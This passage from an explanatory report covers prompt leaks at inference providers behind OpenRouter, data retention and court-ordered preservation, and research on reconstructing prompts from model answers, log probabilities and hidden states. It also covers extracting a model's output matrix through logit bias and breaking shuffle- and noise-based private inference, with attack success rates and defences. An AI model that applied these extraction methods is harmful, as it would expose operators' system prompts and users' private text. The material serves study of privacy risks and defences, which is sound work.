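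Moore also noticed that a provider had refused some of the stolen requests before the model ran, so there were no hidden states, expert selections or logits from which anyone could have rebuilt the text. Moore took this as a sign that the attackers were copying data at the entrance to the provider's infrastructure, where the gateway decrypts it. The attackers could read the same text as the operator, and they needed no knowledge of language models to do so.

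Some of the requests taken in the other two breaches carried a zero-retention flag, according to the anoni.net community's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Zero data retention means a provider doesn't routinely store prompts and answers after it has processed a request. Moore points out that a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside. An intruder can copy requests as they arrive, without relying on the provider's stored data.

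Resellers were a second source of leaks. In an inference marketplace, sellers offer access to models, and each request goes to the seller with the lowest price. A seller who turns on request logging can read and keep customers' prompts, and Cybernews reports that several did so without exploiting a vulnerability or bypassing any controls. The anoni.net community adds that the sellers Dragos traced looked like individuals on home internet connections, who tried to log in to the researchers' test servers one attempt at a time. Anonymous sellers like these have little reputation to keep them honest. They were relays in the sense used here, and they had the prompt in plain text for the same reason every relay does. Dragos didn't name the marketplace or connect it to OpenRouter.

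Systems belonging to a Chinese AI laboratory opened the planted links in more than half of the requests that Moore sent to its models from July to October, and in about two-thirds of the requests marked "no data collection" or zero retention. UA.News reports that requests sent through some American hosts reselling the laboratory's models set off the same visits. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* describes one link that someone in China opened 24 days after the researchers sent it, and that several devices opened afterwards. Dragos also reported that a link had ended up in an internal company chat in China.

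Link visits allow more innocent explanations than stolen keys do, and MiniMax, a Chinese model maker, offered one on 24 November. According to the anoni.net community's summary of the company's notice, MiniMax's security monitoring had extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests, including some with a zero-retention flag. It had stored the addresses in security logs and automatically visited some of them. MiniMax switched the mechanism off on the routes it had confirmed and deleted the recorded addresses. Apart from the visits, it found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or answers had gone to third parties. This could plausibly explain a large number of automatic visits, but an automatic scanner wouldn't explain a link in a company chat. A security log that keeps addresses from zero-retention prompts also stores part of those prompts, which matters a good deal if an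 address is private.

The study can't establish how common such leaks are. Techno-Science points out that it doesn't show that all AI providers disclose conversations. An estimate would depend on how many providers the team tested and how it chose them, not on the two million prompts. The method is also likely to miss leaks, because it detects thieves who use a stolen secret but not those who read prompts and do nothing traceable. The patient's question contains no key or link, so copying it at the same gateway would not have triggered an alarm.

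### What the providers disclosed and what OpenRouter did

Several companies published their own notices in the same weeks. ENTER.CO's Spanish-language report *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* summarises two that show how text can leak without anyone reading a server's memory.

Together AI, which hosts open-weight models, said that an AI coding agent had exposed a credential for one of its code repositories on GitHub. An outsider used the credential to download samples of stored prompts from June and July requests to MiniMax M3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6. The attacker could get these prompts because Together had kept them after answering the requests.

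Novita, another host, disclosed that a routing error had sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax's own service from 28 May to 11 November. Some of these requests had come through OpenRouter. Customers who chose Novita to keep their prompts off MiniMax's servers may have had prompts sent there anyway. They would have had little sign of this from the answers, since the same model or a very similar one produced them. Some of the misrouted requests may also have passed through MiniMax's link scanner, though neither company's account establishes this. A third host, Phala, reported that an attacker had compromised one of its servers.

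OpenRouter responded on 22 November. It announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers, withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints and notified all potentially affected customers. An endpoint is one provider's entry point for one model. Researchers had flagged some of the 125, and OpenRouter added others as a precaution. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. The company hadn't named the three providers by 1 December. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* notes that the published disclosures aren't tied to the removals, so a company that published a notice may not be one of the three.

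OpenRouter also plans to run its own version of the canary test continuously, check network paths for providers that forward requests to others, and ask for assurances and validation before it restores zero-retention status to any endpoint. This is a serious response, but OpenRouter had previously been sending requests that required zero retention to endpoints whose behaviour it had no routine way to test.

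On a relay, zero retention works mainly as a filter on which providers may receive a request. Vercel, a cloud company that runs its own relay, warns developers in its documentation that a successful answer doesn't prove the filter worked. It advises them to check which provider served the request, and to treat an error saying no provider is available as the privacy control working as intended. If developers use their own account with a provider, that account's agreement applies.

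The settings are also easy to confuse. According to the anoni.net community, OpenRouter by default allows requests to go to providers that may store data. A developer can exclude those providers, or use a separate setting to restrict a request to zero-retention endpoints. Turning off training in the account settings excludes providers that train on prompts, but still permits those that only store them. A clinic that had turned off training might reasonably believe that its patients' questions were not being stored.

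### How long providers keep text, and what courts can add

Large providers that sell access directly have also kept text by default, for limited periods. In 2025 OpenAI's terms for developers allowed it to keep prompts and answers for up to 30 days to detect abuse, or longer if the law required it. Authorised employees could read them for engineering support, abuse investigations and legal compliance, and outside contractors could review them for abuse. Developers could avoid these logs if OpenAI approved them for a zero-retention arrangement. Anthropic's commercial terms that year also let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days as standard, but for up to two years if its systems flagged a breach of its usage policy. Google kept prompts sent to its paid Gemini interface for 55 days to look for abuse. It let human reviewers read prompts sent to the free version, and told developers not to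 submit confidential or personal information to that version.

The clinic's patient probably knows none of this, and the clinic may have read the terms only once, though providers can change them. Kerner cites reports from September 2026 that Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton, all technically capable customers with lawyers, had restricted their use of Anthropic's models after a change to its retention policy. Nvidia moved sensitive work to its own models, and Booz Allen barred Anthropic's models from its proprietary cybersecurity work.

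In the same month, OpenAI couldn't rule out that a mathematician's private research had helped one of its models solve part of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. OpenAI may have done nothing wrong, but once text has entered a company's systems, the company may have trouble tracing everywhere it went.

A court can override a deletion policy. In May 2025, in the copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers had brought against OpenAI, US magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had asked it to erase. According to OpenAI, the order covered the consumer versions of ChatGPT, its smaller business plan, and developers without a zero-retention arrangement, but not Enterprise or Edu customers. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended in September 2025, but it still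 had to keep much of what it had already saved. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

The people whose text was in those logs weren't parties to the case and hadn't agreed to any of it. Because of the dispute, how long OpenAI kept their text mattered much more to them than any promise about how it would be used. OpenAI had no logs to preserve for developers with zero retention.

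### Promises and ability

A defender of the ordinary arrangement would reply that most sensitive work already depends on contracts. Hospitals, banks and law firms routinely give outside companies readable data, and rely on confidentiality clauses, audits, access controls and the threat of losing business to protect it. The events of November 2026 give this reply some support, because misconduct or carelessness had consequences when OpenRouter cut off three providers. Retention limits also help, since nobody can steal or subpoena a log that doesn't exist. Together's stored samples and OpenAI's preserved conversations were both exposed because someone had kept them.

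But these measures govern what a company may do with text it can already read. *AI vendors can't be trusted to secure their systems*, a 2026 commentary addressed to newsrooms, points out that even under the common promise not to train on customers' data, prompts still reach the vendor's servers. The vendor may log them there, and a subpoena, an unscrupulous employee or a hacker could then expose them. A contract also binds only the companies that signed it. The clinic may have an agreement with the relay, and the relay with the provider, but neither agreement binds a company to which the provider forwards requests by mistake.

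Audits have a different weakness because they cover past events and mostly find what a company already knows about itself. The three breached hosts didn't know they were losing data, so they would probably have told an auditor that all was well. Novita's routing error lasted more than five months. Moore's canaries did better because they tested what happened to actual requests. A customer can plant them without anyone's permission, but they reveal a leak only after the text has gone.

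How much this matters depends on what the customer fears. Contracts and reputation probably offer decent protection against a large provider deciding to read the patient's question and misuse it, and Dragos recommends going directly to a major provider over using a relay's default pool. The provider's good intentions help much less against an intruder, a rogue employee, a court or a mistake, because all of these can expose the text through access that the provider has given itself. Kerner similarly describes the customer's choice as one between a vendor's promise not to look and proof that it can't.

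Filtering prompts before sending them only partly solves the problem. Software can remove passwords and keys because they have recognisable formats, but a question about missed doses has no such format, and a filter that removed the drug's name would also spoil the answer. Running the model on one's own computers removes the outside operator. The cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list is Nvidia's DGX Spark at $6,950, and Dragos thinks that for most teams, running models locally makes sense only for the most sensitive work.

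Some governments also restrict what their staff may enter into AI systems run by others. The anoni.net community cites October 2023 guidelines from Taiwan's Executive Yuan, the central government's executive branch, which forbid its staff to give generative AI confidential or personal information. The guidelines allow closed models on the government's own premises, depending on the classification of the material and after a check that the environment is secure. Hong Kong's July 2026 guide tells officials not to enter classified or personal data into external AI platforms.

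## What a user can reconstruct from answers and output probabilities

A competitor can open the clinic's website like any patient and question the assistant for as long as the service allows, trying to recover the system prompt, the instructions that the software firm wrote. Asking the assistant to repeat them sometimes works, but a developer can filter such requests. Language model inversion instead tries to reconstruct the prompt from the outputs that the service returns to every user, usually with a second model, called the inverter, trained for this.

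Researchers score reconstructed prompts in several ways, which can give very different results. Exact match is the share of prompts that the inverter reproduces exactly. BLEU and token F1 run from 0 to 100 and measure shared wording, BLEU by short runs of words and F1 by single tokens in any order. Cosine similarity compares embeddings of the two whole texts, so a paraphrase can score highly. In *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024) tried 27 messages that ask Llama 2 Chat for its prompt. The replies never matched the prompt exactly and averaged 11 on BLEU, but they averaged 86 on cosine similarity. Nazir and colleagues left cosine similarity out of their results because its scores all tend to be very high.

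### Ordinary answers

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues built output2prompt for the weakest kind of attacker, who sees only the text of a model's answers. They collected 64 answers from Llama 2 Chat 7B to each of 30,000 prompts, with randomness set high so that the answers would differ. They then trained T5-base, a language model with 222 million parameters, to recover the prompt from the answers. Their version of T5 processes each answer separately before combining the results, which keeps memory use proportional to the number of answers. Training took four hours on one graphics card. The models output2prompt targeted are now old, but later work still uses it as the standard for comparison.

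The inverter recovered 21.1% of 1,000 test prompts exactly. Against the base version of Llama 2, which had not been trained as a chat assistant, it recovered 41.0%. Increasing the number of answers collected from 64 to 256 raised BLEU by less than one point.

An attacker trying to recover a system prompt can choose what to ask the model. Zhang and colleagues used four harmless requests, each for a list of 16 items: sentences in which the assistant describes itself, questions a user could ask it, situations in which it would be useful, and comparisons with ChatGPT. A filter for prompt theft would be unlikely to block any of these. They trained their reconstruction model on 25,000 system prompts that GPT-3.5 had written from descriptions of real apps in OpenAI's GPT Store.

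On similar synthetic prompts, GPT-4o judged that 99% of the recovered versions would probably produce outputs similar to those of the originals. On 29 real prompts from the store, the share fell to 65.5%, and BLEU was only 6.4. The inverter also tended to write about 200 tokens whatever the original's length, so prompts averaging 433 tokens came back at about 204. Used on the clinic's prompt, this method would probably reveal that the assistant serves patients and avoids diagnoses, but not reliably recover which symptoms go to which telephone number.

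An attacker also can't recover instructions that their questions never activate. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a system prompt that makes the model a historian until the user types "CHANGE", and a technologist afterwards. An attacker who doesn't know the keyword gets only the historian's answers, which give no sign of the other instructions.

Later methods need less data or fewer answers. *Reverse Prompt Engineering* (2024) describes one that uses five answers and no training. Ye and colleagues train only an encoder, which turns the answers into vectors from which the target model itself generates the prompt. This needs the target's weights, but matches output2prompt with 20 to 30% of the training data. With Llama 2 Chat as the target, it recovered 10.4% of user prompts exactly, averaged over eight datasets, against 4.0% for output2prompt. It recovered two of 500 synthetic system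 prompts exactly, although GPT-4o judged 94% of its versions to be close to the originals.

Simple defences didn't stop this attack. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes answers more random, from 0.5 to 2.0 only reduced the attack's BLEU score from 35 to 30. Adding noise inside the model worked better, but the smallest useful amount lowered the model's own BLEU score on ordinary answers by about 8%.

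*PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, July 2026) describes the newest text-only method, previous-token prediction, which trains the inverter to write backwards. The attacker has the target model continue from every token in its vocabulary, reverses the resulting texts and trains a new model from scratch on them. Predicting the next token of a reversed text means predicting the previous token of the original. The attacker then does some tuning on 400 real prompts. Given just one reversed answer, the new model continues with the prompt, last token first.

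Suhail and colleagues report 64.8% exact recovery on answers from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small chat model, against 25.4% for output2prompt. But the method can't have recovered 64.8% of the prompts whole. A perfect recovery scores 100 on token F1, so the average F1 would then be at least 64.8, and they report 63.6. The figure may be the share of tokens in the right place, which would still be a large improvement over output2prompt. The test used 100 prompts of the kind people type into ChatGPT, from a collection that the researchers limited to prompts of about 25 to 30 tokens. The same inverter scored 17 on answers from Llama 2 Chat, and its exact recovery also dropped sharply on answers from GPT-4o. Nobody has shown that it works on a page-long system prompt from a leading model.

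When two prompts produce the same answer, no method can tell from that answer alone which one was sent. Ye and colleagues give "3-1" and "1+1" as an example, since both produce "2".

### The next-token distribution

The probabilities for the next token contain information about the prompt that the chosen token doesn't, and in 2023 Morris and colleagues were the first to reconstruct prompts from them. They collected 2.33 million prompts from public datasets, a set called Instructions-2M, and recorded the probabilities that Llama 2 7B gave for the first token after each one. Their inverter was also T5-base, which takes in vectors of 768 numbers, but Llama 2 gives 32,000 probabilities, one for each entry in its vocabulary. So they cut the list of log probabilities into 42 pieces and passed each piece through a small network, which turned it into a vector that T5 could process like a word.

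The inverter recovered 26.6% of held-out prompts exactly from the base model and 23.4% from the chat model. Its mistakes were often in names. It turned a question about the Charles "Chick" Evans Memorial Scholarship into one about the "Charles E. Chen Scholarship Program", and a question about Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* into the same question about Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*. A clinic's system prompt also contains names and numbers, and an attacker can't easily tell which ones the inverter has made up.

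These results assume that the attacker gets the full distribution. Morris and colleagues also considered three more limited kinds of access.

With top-K access, the service returns only the K most likely tokens and their probabilities. The researchers simulated this by blanking out the rest of the probability vector. The largest probabilities were the most useful, but reconstruction remained poor until almost the whole vector was restored. A short list can still reveal some attributes of the input, though this is much less than recovering the text. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that classifiers given only the top 20 logits could predict many attributes of an input that the question was not about, with better-than-chance accuracy after as few as 100 training examples.

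Some services let a caller find the probability of a particular token, either by requesting it or by searching for the smallest logit bias that makes the token the most likely output. Searching for every token takes one query per token for each bit of precision. For a vocabulary of 100,000, *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) estimates that recovering one full probability vector takes about 800,000 calls. If the service also returns the five largest log probabilities, a caller can push several tokens into the top five with each call, which reduces the total to between 20,000 and 25,000 calls.

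In the last case, the user sees only text. Morris and colleagues trained an inverter on single answers, and it recovered no prompts exactly. They concluded that text alone revealed much less than probabilities, and that the only foolproof defence was to return only text and always pick the most likely token. That advice now looks out of date, because about six months later output2prompt recovered 21.1% of prompts exactly by using 64 answers instead of one. Always picking the most likely token stops an attacker from learning anything by repeating a question, but the attacker can still ask different questions.

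An attacker also needs to know roughly which model is answering. When Morris and colleagues tried their Llama 2 Chat 7B inverter on the 13B and 70B versions, token F1 fell from 75.8 to about 43.

### Why a few thousand numbers are enough

Most of a full probability vector is redundant. The model produces its V logits, one for each vocabulary entry, by multiplying the final hidden state h, which has D numbers, by a fixed matrix W:

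ℓ = W h

Llama 2 7B has a hidden size D of 4,096 and a vocabulary size V of 32,000. For any prompt, its logits are a linear combination of the 4,096 columns of the output matrix W, so they lie in a subspace of at most 4,096 dimensions within the 32,000-dimensional space.

Services return log probabilities instead of logits. These differ from the logits by a normalising term that is the same for every token, so subtracting one log probability from another removes it:

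log p_i − log p_r = ℓ_i − ℓ_r = (w_i − w_r) · h

Here w_i is row i of W, and r is any token chosen as the reference. Each difference is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, with weights that don't depend on the prompt. D differences give D equations in D unknowns. If the equations are independent, they determine h, and h determines every other probability. D + 1 log probabilities are then enough to recover all V, so compressing the vector this way loses no information.

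Suppose a toy model's hidden state is a single number h, and its vocabulary has three words with logits 2h, h and −h. If the first word's log probability is 0.7 higher than the second's, then h is 0.7, so a user can work out that the third word's logit is −0.7 without requesting its log probability.

An outside attacker doesn't know W but doesn't need to, because the differences are a fixed mixture of the numbers in h, and an inverter that always receives the same mixture can learn to use it. Finlayson and colleagues also show how to fill in the missing probabilities. An attacker who has collected D independent full vectors can write any new vector as a combination of them, so a few thousand entries of the new vector are enough to work out the rest. They estimate that this reduces the number of calls needed for each further vector to about 800, although collecting the first D vectors still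 takes a large number of calls.

A user can also exploit the same structure to learn about the model itself. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, from 2024, describes sending random prompts to a model and counting how many of the returned vectors are linearly independent. The count stops rising at D. For less than $20, the researchers recovered the matrix W of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, up to an unknown transformation. OpenAI confirmed that their values of D were correct.

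### Several steps of probabilities

Morris and colleagues used the probabilities for a single token because the full vectors are so large. Nazir and colleagues compressed each vector as described above, so they could give the inverter a vector for each token of the answer. They call this method PILS, for prompt inversion from logprob sequences. They used T5-base and Instructions-2M again, with Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B as targets. Even after compression, the vectors for 16 steps of each of two million prompts take more than 500 gigabytes.

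More steps help because the model draws on different parts of the prompt as the answer proceeds. An instruction that matters only to the third sentence may have little effect on the scores for the first word. In one example, the hidden prompt was "Tell me about a time you felt afraid", and Llama 2 Chat replied that it had no personal experiences or emotions, including fear. The inverter could recover "afraid" only once the answer reached "fear". Chat models often paraphrase the question in this way. But the inverter can also recover a word that the answer doesn't repeat, as it did with "felt" at the step where the answer's token was "have".

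The table shows the percentage of prompts recovered exactly from Llama 2 Chat 7B, as reported by Nazir and colleagues. The inverters were trained on Instructions-2M, so the other two columns test them on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, namely programming requests and messages from Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers. The figures for Morris and colleagues come from a version optimised for Llama 2 Chat 7B.

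| Method | What the attacker gets | Instructions-2M | Programming requests | Anthropic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best message asking for the prompt | one answer | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues (output2prompt) | 64 answers | 21.1 | 16.9 | 1.2 |
| Morris and colleagues | probabilities at one step | 23.4 | 8.2 | 6.6 |
| Nazir and colleagues (PILS), one step | compressed probabilities at one step | 24.3 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
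| Nazir and colleagues (PILS), 64 steps | compressed probabilities at 64 steps | 51.1 | 60.5 | 13.0 |

The inverter in the last row was trained on 32 steps but did better when given 64. PILS did less well against Llama 3.1 Instruct, recovering 32.6% of the Instructions-2M prompts and 5.1% of the Anthropic ones. Nazir and colleagues think the newer model's more thorough training in safety and following instructions makes it harder to invert. A model's size alone may offer less protection, since Morris and colleagues inverted GPT-2 models of different sizes with almost equal success.

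PILS does much worse on system prompts, which are the main thing an outside user would want. It scored 7.7 on BLEU on a public collection of role-playing instructions for ChatGPT, and 10.8 on prompts from the GPT Store. After the researchers tuned the inverter on 50 examples from each set, token F1 reached 50.7 and 43.7, so it got roughly half of the words right. They suspect that chat training discourages models from revealing system messages, and say that progress would need a large collection of real ones. PILS also transferred badly from one model to another. When trained on Llama 2 and tested on Mistral 7B, it had a token F1 of 37.7 on the Instructions-2M prompts, against 61.0 for output2prompt, which probably picked up fewer of Llama's peculiarities because it learned only from text.

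### What interfaces return now

Before publishing *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, the researchers warned the affected companies, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. One defence the paper suggests is to forbid requests that combine logit bias with returned log probabilities, a combination that made the attack ten times cheaper. Another is to replace logit bias with a list of banned tokens. According to Nazir and colleagues, logit bias was still available in mid-2025, though some interfaces had deprecated it.

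OpenAI has raised the number of log probabilities users can request per token on models that return them. *Using logprobs* (2023) gives a maximum of five alternatives per token. OpenAI's current Java library documentation, *Class ChatCompletionTokenLogprob.TopLogprob*, covers the 20 most likely tokens, and a developer confirmed in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* that a request for 20 worked on the small model GPT-4.1 nano.

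Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, are more restrictive. A post in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, on OpenAI's forum, says that none of the company's reasoning models had returned log probabilities since o1-preview. Later models returned them when the developer turned reasoning off. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers who tested GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 with reasoning off got the log probability of the chosen token. GPT-5.1 also returned five alternatives, but the other models mostly failed with a server error when asked for two or more. One developer later got 20 from GPT-5.4, so some of these failures were probably bugs rather than policy.

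LangChain, a toolkit for building AI applications, documents a setting in Google's interface for 1 to 20 candidates per step, but the setting no longer works on newer models. *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a post by J_Kvt on Google's developer forum, reported that those two models returned no log probabilities, although Gemini 2.5 Flash did. A reply confirmed that this was intentional for all 3.X models but gave no reason, so the change may be unrelated to the 2024 attack.

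These limits matter a lot for PILS, which needs the log probabilities of the same few thousand tokens at every step. A list of the 20 likeliest tokens is too short, and the tokens on it change from step to step. For a model the size of GPT-3.5 Turbo, 32 steps would take about 147,000 log probabilities. On services that return no log probabilities, the best 2024 attack needs 3.7 queries to recover each one. At that rate, one system prompt would take more than half a million queries, and the attack works only where the service still offers logit bias. Outside users of the leading closed models must therefore rely mostly on the text of the answers.

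### What the operator gets without a query

The operator's server computes every logit at every step, so the operator only has to save them. The operator faces no rate limits and gets more precise values than any search with logit bias can produce. The operator also has the hidden state itself, while an outsider can recover only an unknown mixture of its values.

The bigger difference is that one request is enough, so someone with the saved logits from the patient's only question about warfarin could use PILS on them straight away. An ordinary operator already has the text, so this matters mainly to the last participant in distributed inference, or to an operator that has deleted its text logs but kept the logits. Both also have hidden states, and inverting those directly works better, so for them the 51.1% in the table is closer to a minimum than a maximum.

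### Using inversion to check a provider

Most of this research treats the person reconstructing the prompt as an attacker, but a user may have good reasons to want to know what instructions a model has received. In *Stealing Secret Prompts With 3× Accuracy*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) point out that providers routinely add hidden system messages or otherwise change users' prompts. They give the hypothetical example of a provider that secretly instructs its model to put subtle bugs or backdoors into users' code. Morris and colleagues argue that secret prompts make language models harder to evaluate and regulate. If a developer buys access through a relay, the relay could also alter the prompt.

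The objection is that the same tool lets a competitor copy the clinic's assistant. Zhang and colleagues answer that developers shouldn't rely on secret prompts in the first place, and their position is stronger because ordinary answers reveal so much. Their advice protects passwords and customer data, which a developer can leave out of a prompt, better than it protects carefully written instructions, which the assistant needs to work.

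Inversion is also currently a fairly weak auditing tool, because an inverter produces fluent text whether or not it is right, as the invented scholarship shows. A user who accused a provider based on a reconstruction alone could easily be wrong. The high scores for meaning are still encouraging, since an auditor doesn't need the exact wording. An auditor can partly check a reconstructed prompt by running it through the same model and comparing the new answers with the originals, as Suhail and colleagues did. Different prompts can produce similar answers, so this check can rule out a bad reconstruction but can't prove that one is correct.

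Finlayson and colleagues suggest that customers could check whether a provider had quietly changed or replaced a model, and they would like providers to keep log probabilities available for this reason. The set of logit vectors that a model can produce is specific to that model, so it works as a signature. The check recovers no text, and it wouldn't detect a new system prompt, which changes the hidden state but not the output matrix W.

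The instructions that would worry an auditor most may also be the hardest to find. A provider that wanted to sabotage code would probably limit the instruction to certain customers or kinds of program. An auditor who asked the model to describe itself would then fail to trigger the instruction, just like the attacker who never types "CHANGE".

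## Reconstructing a prompt from hidden states

An outside user of a leading closed model sees little beyond the text of its answers. Someone who has the model's hidden states is much better placed to reconstruct the prompt, and with the weights as well, they can usually recover it word for word without training an inverter.

### Who has hidden states but not the text

An ordinary provider computes hidden states from a prompt it can already read, but a participant in distributed inference may receive only the states. Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) explain why people accept this arrangement in *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*. A model such as OPT-175B needs more than 350 gigabytes of graphics memory, which few people can afford, so users pool their graphics cards. The user's own machine runs the first layers and sends only the output of the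 last layer it runs, so the prompt itself never leaves that machine. A phone that computes a few layers and passes the result to a cloud server works the same way, as a chain of two participants.

Participants usually have the weights of the whole model too, because these systems mostly run open-weight models. A company that spread a closed model's layers over other people's machines would be giving the weights away, as Ye and colleagues point out.

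Some designs for private inference also give a host hidden states instead of text. Dong and colleagues mention deployments that run part of the model inside protected hardware and the rest outside it. Other designs send the host scrambled states. A safety auditor may receive states without prompts, and a thief may find files of states stored for research.

An attacker might be able to get a hidden state without a file. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes how to infer a hidden state from physical measurements of a small device running a model, and then use it to reconstruct the prompt's general meaning.

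### Testing one token at a time

A token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. Suppose a participant has the weights and receives the layer 10 states for the patient's question. The first state depends on the first token alone, so the participant runs each entry in the vocabulary through the first ten layers until one, "I", gives the same numbers. The participant then tries "I" followed by each entry, compares the results with the second state, and finds "missed". The participant repeats this to the end of the question.

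For a prompt of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000, this takes at most

100 × 128,000 = 12.8 million tests

The search takes little compute because the attacker can use each hidden state to confirm one token before guessing the next. Guessing all 100 tokens at once would mean searching 128,000^100 combinations, or about 10^511.

In the clinic's case the system prompt comes first, so an attacker has to recover it once before testing anything that patients typed.

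Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) showed in *Hidden No More* that this search works in practice, and knew of no earlier demonstration. Their companion paper, *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (2025), gives more detail. The attack uses a language model to predict which tokens are likely to come next and tests those first, which cut the average from half the vocabulary to about 100 tests per token. It also avoids repeating work on tokens it has already confirmed. A 50-token prompt took about two minutes instead of many hours. At that rate, the patient's question would take less than a minute.

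Even the correct candidate's hidden state rarely matches the observed one exactly, because graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, which changes the rounding. The attack therefore adds up the absolute differences between the two states and accepts the first candidate whose total falls below a threshold. If none does, it takes the closest. The researchers set the threshold using 50 practice prompts, which a real attacker could also do.

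The main test used 1,000 web texts, cut to at most 50 tokens, on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, at six layers from the 1st to the 26th. The attack recovered every Gemma prompt exactly at all six layers. On Llama it recovered every prompt up to layer 16, 99.9% at layer 21 and 99.7% at layer 26. A smaller test with prompts of more than 200 tokens gave similar results.

There were few errors, and most came from the shortcut. When a text contained a stray line break or an accidental repetition, such as "the price price was high", the language model sometimes proposed a wrong token that passed the threshold before it proposed the right one. Searching the whole vocabulary would avoid these errors but take much longer.

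The attack also depends on candidate tokens producing clearly different hidden states. If two candidates produced matching states at every position, the attacker would have to follow 2^100 possible paths through a 100-token prompt.

### Scrambled and noised states

Cryptographic methods let several parties compute on data that none of them can read, but Thomas and colleagues describe these methods as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. Some designers therefore tried showing the host hidden states with their numbers shuffled into a secret order. In a scheme called STIP, the user shuffles the numbers in each token's embedding, and the model's developer shuffles the weights to match. The host runs the shuffled model on the shuffled embeddings, and the user puts the result back in order.

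*PermLLM* (2024) combines shuffling with cryptography and generates a token every three seconds on ChatGLM-6B. The paper calls the privacy loss negligible but lists its non-standard assumption about random shuffling as a limitation.

The designers were confident in shuffling because a state with 4,096 numbers can be ordered in more than 10^13,000 ways, too many to try. But the attacker only needs to find the token, not the order. Thomas and colleagues sort the numbers in the observed state and in each candidate token's state before comparing them. If the true state is (3, −1, 2) and the host receives (2, 3, −1), sorting turns both into (−1, 2, 3).

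PermLLM also shuffles the positions, so the host doesn't know which state belongs to which token, but this doesn't help much either. Only the first token's state depends on a single token, so the attacker computes a state for each candidate first token and compares it with all the shuffled states. When one matches, the attacker removes that state and searches the rest for the one that depends on the first token and one more. With both kinds of shuffling, the attack still recovered at least 99.0% of prompts perfectly on Gemma and at least 97.6% on Llama, at every layer tested.

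STIP and a similar scheme, Centaur, keep the table of token embeddings from the host, which should stop it from testing candidates. In many models, though, the host has the same table in transposed form, as the matrix that produces the logits. In other models, the host could collect embeddings from repeated requests.

The designers of both schemes also cited a theorem about distance correlation, a statistical measure of how closely two sets of data are related. It implies that shuffled data are, on average, less closely related to the original data than a single number computed from the original is. Thomas and colleagues reply that a weak correlation doesn't rule out exact recovery, because an attacker only has to tell apart the entries of a vocabulary, and one number per candidate may be enough for that. The theorem also treats each token separately, while the attack uses the fact that each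 state depends on earlier tokens.

Adding noise seems a more natural defence, since it blurs the differences the search relies on. The companion paper tests several kinds of noise on Gemma. The table gives the attacker's highest ROUGE-L score across the six layers. ROUGE-L runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of one text's word sequence appears in another. The last column gives the altered model's score on LiveBench, a broad test of ability, as a percentage of the original model's. Scores slightly above 100% are within the test's normal variation.

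| Change | Recovery, states in order | Recovery, numbers and positions shuffled | Model's ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Random noise on embeddings, standard deviation 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 101.4% |
| Random noise on embeddings, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 5.8% |
| Random vector placed before the prompt | 0.93 | 0.19 | 102.9% |
| Weights rounded to 8 bits | 0.89 | 0.73 | 97.6% |
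| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 0.88 | 0.71 | 92.2% |

Noise alone gave little protection. The larger amount made the model almost useless, and the attacker could still read most of the prompt. The smaller amount left the model's ability intact and, combined with the designers' shuffling, stopped the attack, probably because sorting discards which number is which and leaves less to separate similar tokens. The abstract of *Hidden No More* describes the attack as effective against various permutation and noise-based defences, but in these tests it was effective against each defence alone and not against the two combined.

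Thomas and colleagues suggest the combination as a possible fix for STIP and Centaur, but warn that an improved attack might still succeed. They haven't broken a shuffle that can move any number anywhere in the table of states.

### Giving each machine only some of the states

*Cascade*, by Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, proposes a defence that splits the token positions among several machines. Suppose one machine holds states 1, 2, 7 and 8. It can identify tokens 1 and 2, but the next state it can check is the seventh, so it has to guess five tokens (3 to 7) at once. With Gemma's vocabulary of 256,000, this takes up to 256,000^5 tests, or about 10^27. At a billion tests a second, the search could last more than 30 billion years. A second group of machines handles attention between positions, and the defence splits their work too, so that they don't have access to too many positions.

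The calculation treats every string of five tokens as equally likely, but an attacker could try plausible strings first, as in the ordinary attack. If each token again took about 100 guesses, five tokens would take about ten billion, or roughly eight years at the speed of the researchers' own attack and less with more hardware. The gap is adjustable, and a cautious operator would set it wider than the worst-case figure suggests.

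Each machine can also read some of the text directly, because it starts with the embeddings of its own tokens and an embedding identifies its token. The settings that best resisted reconstruction gave machines runs of eight consecutive tokens, which is long enough to reveal a phrase like "two doses of warfarin". A fine-tuned language model had trouble filling in the rest, scoring 0.22 on ROUGE-L with eight machines and runs of eight tokens, compared with 0.70 with four machines and single tokens.

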